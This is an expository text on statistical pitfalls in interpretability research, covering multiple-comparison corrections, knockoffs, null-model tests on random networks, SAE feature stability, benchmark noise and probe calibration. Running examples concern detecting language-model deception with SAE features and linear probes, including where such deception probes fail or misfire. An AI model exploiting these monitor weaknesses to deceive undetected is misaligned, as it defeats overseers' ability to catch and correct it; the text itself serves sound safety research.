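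The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features and an overall level of 0.05, a single feature needs a p-value below about 3 in a million. This keeps the chance of even one false match in the whole search to at most 5 per cent, whether or not the features are independent. However, many real but modest associations miss this threshold.

The alternative is to accept some false matches and limit their share. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false matches among all the matches reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

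$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. The $k$ features with the smallest p-values then count as matches. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and 200 of the 16,384 features have p-values below 0.00122. If no feature had any real association, about 20 would fall below that cutoff by luck, which is a tenth of the 200, so all 200 pass. Bonferroni would have kept only those below 0.000003.

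*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) explains that this guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain positive ways. For any other dependence, it points to a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli. According to *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for finding features in genetic sequences, this version makes the cutoffs stricter by a factor of $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. For 16,384 features, that factor is about ten. For readers who don't know these procedures, *SeqMaestro* recommends giving the number of matches at the chosen cutoff and the number that would have appeared with no signal present.

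A false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings in a list. If a researcher finds 200 features at a rate of 10 per cent and then writes a paper about the one with the most interesting label, the 10 per cent doesn't apply to that feature. The measured strength of a selected match is also likely to be too high, because choosing the features with the largest measured effects favours those that were overestimated by chance. Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse. The remedy is to measure the selected features again on new data.

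*Glyph* (2026), a study of SAE features from clinical data, tested whether its associations held in other groups of patients. The researchers first looked for associations between features and patient outcomes at one site, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00000008 (about 600,000 tests at an overall level of 0.05). They then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to three held-out groups of patients, two of them from other sites. They counted an association as reproducible in a group if it had the same direction as before and was significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5 per cent.

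None of these corrections protects against a real association with the wrong explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 on 300 sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They tested all 24,576 features of a GPT-2 SAE to find which were more active when the model got the name wrong. Using Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, they found 146 significant features. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys" and had a corrected p-value below one in ten billion.

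That feature barely activated except on the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of these. The association was certainly not luck, but the feature was responding to a word in the prompt, and removing the feature did not restore the model's accuracy. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sentences with four other random seeds, GPT-2 still failed on most of the "keys" sentences, but a different feature ranked first each time.

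### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs, described here as in *Panning for Gold* (2016), control the false discovery rate differently. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features, but the researcher generates them without looking at the outcome, so they contain no information about it that the real features lack. The researcher then compares each real feature with its copy.

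Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAE features for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. From an SAE with 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, generated 512 knockoffs, and trained a classifier on all 1,024. A penalty in the training pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. The score of feature $j$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

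$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with strongly negative scores therefore serves as an estimate of how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method selects all features with a score of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value for which

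$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar concluded that about 25 per cent of the examined features carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow. The test measures what a feature adds to the other 511, so two nearly identical sentiment features could both fail because each makes the other redundant. A feature can also fail because its signal is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. Useless features should have positive and negative scores equally often, so the surplus of positive scores suggests that roughly 150 or more features carried some signal, which is more than the method selected.

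The guarantee of a 10 per cent false discovery rate also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations followed a bell curve. But SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, and one of the ten highest-scoring features was inactive on 95 per cent of the sentences. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) studies when bell-curve knockoffs still work for data with a different distribution, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily invalidate the method. *Panning for Gold* checked its own approximation by simulating outcomes on real genetic data. A similar simulation on SAE activations would show how close the rate is to 10 per cent.

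Keeping only the 512 most active features saved computation and made the estimates more stable, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that this may miss rare and important features. A feature for deception could well be one of them.

Burns and colleagues warn that ordinary knockoffs are poorly suited to explaining a model when the outcome is the model's own output. A network computes its output from all its inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least slightly, and the hypothesis of no connection is false for every input. Enkhbayar avoids this problem by using people's labels of the sentences as the outcome. The result can then indicate which features carry information about a sentence's tone, but not whether Pythia uses them.

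Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the way activations vary with behaviour on natural prompts doesn't, in general, determine what would happen if someone changed a feature. They illustrate this with a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. Their search, which controlled the false discovery rate, selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards for its contrast, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

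### Combining partial evidence

Researchers often have several partial matches that support the same claim. Suppose three features fire, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 for the claim that a reply is deceptive. One ratio of 5 raises a prior probability of 1 in 100 to only 4.8 per cent. Multiplying all three ratios gives 125, which raises the same prior to 56 per cent.

Multiplying is correct only if the features are independent given the claim, meaning that among deceptive replies, one feature firing doesn't change how likely the others are to fire, and the same is true among honest replies. Independence is especially likely to fail among honest replies, because a single word such as "fraud" can make all three features fire. If three features always fire together, they provide no more evidence than one.

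In general, the second feature's likelihood ratio has to account for the first feature having fired. If each feature fires on 50 per cent of deceptive replies and 10 per cent of honest ones, each has a ratio of 5 on its own. But among replies on which the first has fired, the second might fire on 60 per cent of the deceptive ones and 50 per cent of the honest ones. Its ratio is then 1.2, and the combined ratio is 6 instead of 25.

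Features from one dictionary are seldom independent, since they are all computed from the same activations, and the overlap can be extreme. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results, the top feature alone predicted GPT-2's failures with a score of 0.839, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top five features together scored 0.838, and the top ten scored 0.837. All ten had very large effect sizes, but listing them as ten pieces of evidence would have counted the same evidence ten times.

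Evidence of a different kind is more likely to strengthen an interpretation. Poldrack gives the example of an imaging study of moral dilemmas, in which the researchers inferred emotional involvement from brain activity and supported the inference with a matching pattern in response times. The equivalent for a language model would be to pair a feature with evidence from the model's behaviour. Pairing it with an activation verbaliser is less useful because the verbaliser reads the same activations, so the same misleading cue could affect both.

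Features that don't fire belong in the calculation too. Suppose the claim predicts that a certain feature should fire, and the researcher finds no such feature active. How much this counts against the claim depends on whether the dictionary contains the feature, which is hard to know in advance. Let $c$ be the chance that it does, $r$ the feature's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The likelihood ratio for its absence is

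$$\frac{1 - c\,r}{1 - c\,f}$$

If there is an even chance that the dictionary contains the feature, and the feature has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio when it does not fire is $0.6/0.995$, or about 0.6. This lowers the probability of the claim from 50 to 38 per cent. If the researcher knows from other texts that the dictionary has the feature, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the dictionary has it, the ratio is 0.92 and its failure to fire hardly matters. Low recall also weakens this evidence, as with the rare features that stopped firing when somebody paraphrased the text.

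A missing feature is therefore usually mild evidence against a claim, but omitting it biases the report. If three expected features fire and four don't, a report that mentions only the three makes the claim look stronger than it is. It is also a mistake to conclude from the missing features that the model lacks the information. Hu and colleagues cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task details from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them. A model can likewise spread a concept over many features, none of which would be labeled with that concept.

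### The objection that priors are guesswork

Nobody knows how often a language model deceives its users, so any prior for deception may seem arbitrary. If the prior is a guess, the posterior is partly a guess too, and a researcher could choose a prior that gives the answer they want.

But leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who reads a firing as "the model is probably deceiving the user" has assumed a base rate without stating it, and with a likelihood ratio of 80 that base rate must be above 1 in 81. Researchers can instead report the likelihood ratio, which they can measure, and show what follows from it under several base rates:

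| Base rate | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 80 | Ratio of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 90% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 45% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

In 2006, Poldrack plotted the posterior against every possible prior for each size of brain region. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, similarly propose reporting precision under stated base rates for systems that interrupt video calls they classify as fraudulent.

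The objection is stronger against the likelihood ratio itself, which, like precision, depends on the choice of negatives. The deception feature fires on 2 per cent of plain honest statements and 40 per cent of court reports about fraud. If 5 per cent of the honest texts are such reports, the feature's overall false positive rate is 3.9 per cent and its likelihood ratio is 23. If half of them are, the ratio is only 4.3. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on a guess about how common each kind of misleading text is.

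Where people can check individual cases, a researcher can measure a feature's precision without estimating the base rate, by reading a random sample of its firings in the text of interest. If 7 of 100 firings are correct, the precision in that text is about 7 per cent. This usually takes less work than estimating the base rate, since finding a concept that occurs once in 1,000 passages means reading thousands of them.

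When nobody can check a claim case by case, such as the claim that a model privately suspected a test, the prior remains a judgement. A researcher can still state how high the prior has to be for the claim to be more likely than not. For a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the threshold is about 30 per cent, and a reader who thinks such suspicions are rarer than that should not accept the claim on this evidence alone.

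## Comparing a finding with what the method finds in a null model

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found statistically significant responses to the photographs in parts of the salmon's brain. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, and the analysis tested each cube separately. If each cube has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about 130 will pass. Corrections for multiple comparisons deal with such false matches.

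The dead salmon could not judge emotions, so any finding had to come from the method. This suggests a more general check for interpretability researchers, who can run their method on a null model, such as a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 film-review sentences through it, and found activations that correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative. They expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove these correlations. Such a correction helps less when a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

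### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a null model that resembles the real one but lacks the mechanism in question. They then make $B$ random versions of it, called draws, run the whole method on each, and compute the same score every time. For a probe, the score could be its accuracy on texts it has not seen. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores at least as high as the real score}\}}{B + 1}$$

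Suppose a probe on the real model is 85 per cent accurate. If probes on 3 of 100 random networks are at least as accurate, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. If probes on 30 of them are, the p-value is 0.31, and the real model's score is unremarkable.

Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of draws. With $B$ draws, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. A finding tested with 20 draws can therefore meet the usual threshold of 0.05 only if every null score is lower than the real one.

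### Three findings from probes

The researchers applied this test to three probing results, with 100 null draws each. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each text and trained a separate probe on each layer, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as trained BERT for each layer. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

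A random network can do well here because it still turns each word into its own fixed pattern of numbers. The average of these patterns over a text then depends on which words occur in it, so a probe can learn that texts containing "awful" tend to be negative.

The second experiment tested how well probes could identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and they did so by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common category.

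The third used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to test whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. This time the null model kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45 per cent. In the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null model. This is very strong evidence that these layers add something, although most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

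A model can fail such a test and still contain the information. A probe can read sentiment from BERT's activations, so they do contain information about it. The result undermines the stronger claim that BERT computed or learned this information, because a network that has learned nothing also passes it along from the words. Likewise, the researchers warn against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. A real difference could also be too small to detect with 1,000 sentences.

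### Saliency maps and SAEs on random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used random weights to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that these maps can still look plausible after the weights are randomized. A researcher who judges a map by whether it highlights sensible parts of the image would therefore accept maps from a network that has learned nothing.

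In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test on SAE labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the score measured how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the features. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.

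A null model can also score low. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word no longer had the same embedding each time, the labels did little better than chance. Random networks also scored relatively low in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference between trained and random ones. The overlap between trained and random networks is therefore a finding about larger models, not all models.

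The features of random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. Features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, even in later layers, whereas later-layer features in trained networks fired on a wider range. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate for a feature of a random network, so a high average label score is no evidence that a model has learned abstract concepts. Checking whether a feature labelled "deception" fires on lies that share no vocabulary would be more informative.

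In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. Their random baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. In these baselines, some parts of the SAE could not learn freely. One baseline kept the features' directions at their random starting values. Another froze the weights that determine which inputs make a feature fire. In the mildest, called soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means that two directions are the same).

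The soft-frozen baseline came closest to the trained SAEs, but it is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room for learning in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did worse on several measures. In one type of SAE, the fully trained version explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79 per cent, and the two stricter versions only about 60 per cent. With random weights determining when features fire, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7.

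The label scores also came from the lenient kind of test, in which all the counterexamples are random texts. So these results are good evidence that a high label score isn't enough to validate a feature, which is how Korznikov and colleagues present them, but weaker evidence that training an SAE achieves little.

A second experiment in the same paper used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so the SAEs' results could be checked against them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, while the TopK type recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most frequent. The type of SAE matters a great deal. In a simpler setting where all features were equally common, TopK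 recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, while a close relative, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features fired independently of one another, unlike real ones, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a dictionary contains any particular rare concept.

### What each null model can rule out

Different null models keep different parts of the original, so beating them supports different claims:

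| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher real score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the texts | Training contributed to the result |
| Random weights after trained embeddings | Also what the model learned about single tokens | The later layers contributed |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | The activations are related to the labels by more than luck |
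| Randomly rotated activations | Their lengths and the angles between them | The result depends on particular directions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Further training contributed |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest of these to do, because the researcher only has to reassign "deceptive" and "honest" among the texts at random and repeat the analysis. But a finding can easily beat the shuffled labels for the wrong reason. A sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights should do better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, because words are related to sentiment. The "cryptographic keys" feature that predicted GPT-2's errors would also pass this test, because its association with those errors was real.

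Rotating all the activations is of little use as a null model for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe retrained on the rotated activations can get the same score with rotated weights. Rotation is more useful for testing a claim about single neurons, or about an existing SAE that the researcher doesn't retrain.

Random weights make a poor null model for a claim about a specific concept, because a trained model differs from a random one in almost everything, including grammar and knowledge of the world. If a "deception" feature matches lies better than anything in a random network, training contributed to it, but the feature may still respond to legal language or to an accusing tone. The ideal null model would have learned everything except deception, and nobody knows how to build one. The practical substitute is to test the feature on close negatives, such as honest court reports about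 fraud.

The choice of null model also depends on computing time. Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes little computation, but running the whole method on random networks is much slower when the method includes training an SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each SAE for Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so 20 null draws would take about ten days.

### Repeating the search in every draw

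If the researcher found a feature by searching a dictionary, the null analysis has to include the same search. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, and each one randomly labels 100 texts as deceptive or not, when half of them are deceptive. A typical feature will label about 50 texts correctly. If the features are independent, the best one will label about 70 correctly by chance. A single feature chosen in advance would have only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of labeling at least 70 correctly, but that probability doesn't apply to a feature chosen because it scored best.

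A fair comparison sets the best match in the real dictionary against the best match in each null draw. A researcher who instead compares the best real feature with the same-numbered feature in each draw can mistake luck for a discovery. With shuffled labels, the researcher searches all 16,384 features again after each shuffle and records the top score. With random networks, they train a new SAE on each network and search its features. If they tried several layers and thresholds on the real model, they have to try the same ones in every draw.

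Comparing the best scores also takes far fewer null draws than testing each feature separately. With $B$ null draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. The Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features requires a p-value of about 3 in a million, so testing each feature separately would take about 328,000 draws. Comparing the best scores requires only one test, for which 20 draws can be enough.

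Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this kind of comparison on a small chat model. They looked for features that were more active when the model answered introspective questions in philosophical vocabulary than when it wrote recipes or car-repair instructions. They shuffled the responses between the groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference for any feature. If the largest real difference exceeds all 200 shuffled differences, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

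A p-value that low makes luck a poor explanation for what the search found. But philosophical answers and recipes differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, so almost any SAE should have some feature that separates them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ranked their features by a different score, and their top-ranked feature was not the one with the largest difference. The shuffles can therefore show that the two groups differ in some feature, but not what the top-ranked feature represents.

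### Whether a feature appears again

An SAE starts from random weights, so a feature could be an accident of that start. To check, researchers can train the SAE again with a different random seed and look for a feature with nearly the same direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared under both seeds.

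Later results vary widely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, that differed only in their seeds. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, a threshold far too high to reach by chance in GPT-2's activations. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

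*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable when the SAE allowed 64 active features at a time, 56 per cent when it allowed 128, and almost none when it allowed 256. These rates vary too much for a single figure to describe the reliability of SAE features, so a researcher has to check the feature in question.

The unstable features, which Gerasimov and colleagues found in almost no other SAE, were mostly minor. They fired less often than the stable features, and their labels tended to describe fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent for the stable features. Removing unstable features did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many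 to make up for their lower frequency.

A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real in the model. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, but each SAE divided that region differently. If a "deception" feature appears in 2 of 10 SAEs, the model may well have some structure related to deception, but the researcher has little reason to think that this particular direction is the model's own unit. The researcher would have to make the claim about the region instead, and test that claim separately.

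A feature's reappearance across SAEs doesn't confirm its label either. A feature for the word "wait" could reappear in every SAE and be mislabeled "reasoning" each time. Reappearance also doesn't replace a null model, since SAEs trained on a random network might also agree with one another about that network's single-token features.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, but one SAE may be enough for an initial screen. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics from a single SAE predicted which features would be stable across retraining. The predictions scored 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This screen can help researchers choose which features to examine, but it will misjudge some, so an important feature would still need to be checked by retraining.

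### When the score itself is unreliable

Comparisons with null models and between seeds assume that the score measures a useful property. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAE quality. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores was noise in the test.

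Label scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different at the 95 per cent level. If the noise was similar in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small. Other tests were much noisier. One version of Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which checks whether removing features harms a probe for one concept more than probes for related concepts, had an average score of 0.094, and two runs had to differ by at least 0.083.

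A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also needed SAEs of known quality. He trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a collection of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of which depend on others as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". He also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features. On Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which measures how well removing features corrects a biased probe, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the usual setting.

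A null model shows how high a score can go when there is nothing to find. The perfect SAE provides a known correct answer, which shows whether success gets a high score. The reasoning-feature test by Ma and colleagues lacked this second check.

In some versions, the SCR and TPP scores also fell as the SAE trained. Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable score came from a test that uses small groups of features to classify texts from 113 datasets. Even this test did not reliably distinguish slightly different versions of one SAE design. For several scores, the best version was different for each of three training seeds, so a researcher who trained each version once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

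The audit could not check label scores against a known answer, because artificial features have no meaning that words could describe. Label scores are fairly repeatable, but nobody has validated them this way, and the results from random networks suggest that simple features get high scores as easily as abstract ones.

### Better methods or better statistics

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far for these problems, such as limits on a probe's complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Recognising them as such makes it easier to apply them consistently. Some researchers may instead see the problems as faults in particular methods, which better methods will fix. The difference between TopK and BatchTopK on artificial data gives this view some support, since the choice of SAE there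 mattered more than any statistical test could.

The artificial data support that reply too. When some features were rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained the same share of the variance, which is the usual measure of quality, but one recovered about five times as many true features as the others. Researchers could tell which method was better only by checking the results against the known features.

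The same paper calls removing dead salmons a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can all beat a null model. Choosing between them takes further evidence, usually from interventions. The paper also exempts exploratory work from the null comparison, since its purpose is to generate hypotheses. Someone who finds a possible "deception" feature while browsing a dictionary can reasonably publish it as a lead without comparing it with a null model. But the exemption no longer applies if a developer cites the same feature as evidence in a safety assessment.

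## What a probe's output supports

For each text, a probe gives a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the concept is present. If the probe does better than a null model, the number probably reflects something the model learned. But doing better than a null model doesn't establish that the number is a probability or that the model uses the information the probe reads.

### From training to a score

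A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction with one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is an offset. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a sum of 2.2 gives 0.9. Researchers label each training text $y = 1$ if it is deceptive and $y = 0$ if it is honest, then adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

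$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

A deceptive text with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to this loss, while an honest text with the same score adds 2.3.

If the probe were calibrated, about 90 per cent of the replies scoring around 0.9 would be deceptive. Training doesn't guarantee calibration on new replies. An activation has thousands of entries, and if there are fewer training texts than entries, some direction almost always separates the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training can then keep lowering the loss by making $w$ and $b$ larger. Doubling both moves a score of 0.9 to 0.99 without changing the order of any two texts. How extreme the scores become therefore depends on when training stops and how heavily it penalises large weights, which are unrelated to deception.

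Training sets also usually contain equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts. If only one reply in 100 is deceptive when the probe is in use, a score of 0.9 that was correct for the balanced set corresponds to about an 8 per cent chance of deception. New replies may also differ from the training texts in topic, length or style, which can affect the score unpredictably.

To calibrate a probe, a researcher has to label a random sample of the replies it will score and check what share is deceptive in each band of scores. If 30 of 100 replies scoring around 0.9 are deceptive, a score of 0.9 should be read as a probability of roughly 0.3, give or take 0.09. The researcher can fit a curve that converts every score to a probability, but it will hold only while the material stays similar. This kind of calibration isn't possible for concepts that nobody can label case by case, such as a private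 suspicion of being tested.

A probe can be useful without calibration. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect prompts asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose a threshold on one set of prompts and count the errors on others, so they never have to interpret a score as a probability.

### Information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses

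A probe that does well on unseen texts supports the claim that the concept can be decoded from that layer. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. If the probe succeeds, refusal is decodable from that layer, but they argue that this doesn't justify saying that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. "Encodes" is therefore a risky verb too. An earlier layer might have detected that the request mentions weapons, and this could affect both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

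Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the labelled texts, whether or not later layers of the model use that direction. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe was accurate but steering with its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a great deal of information in activations, and that researchers still need to consider what follows from its presence.

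The probe may also do some of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If "dog" drew the tag for verbs, it counted as a verb in every sentence. Unlike shuffled labels, these tags are consistent, so a probe can get them right on new sentences, but only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

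| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer ranks higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

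A similar control for a deception probe would label each scenario in the dataset "deceptive" or "honest" at random and give every reply in that scenario the same label. If the probe gets 85 per cent of new replies right when trained on the real labels and 80 per cent when trained on the random ones, it may mostly be recognising scenarios.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random tag. It keeps the real labels and instead compares the activations with a version stripped of context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that this criterion and selectivity have very similar errors when both use cross-entropy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly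 a probe can transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises memorising without needing to tune the probe for selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. Researchers still use selectivity, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and it remains an easy way to catch a probe that can learn almost anything.

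### Deception probes on ten datasets

Papers on deception probes usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured it for probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

The probe's training data paired each factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and, separately, with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to identify from the model's activations which instruction it had received. The data left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. The training labels therefore refer to the instruction, not to lies that the model chose to tell.

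The standard version of this probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets of the model's own replies. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of questions that put the model under pressure to lie. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, it truthfully answered a question about known software faults, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

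Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is partly due to luck, because the winning probes were chosen on the same data used to score them. But the choices weren't all arbitrary, since the best probe on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance.

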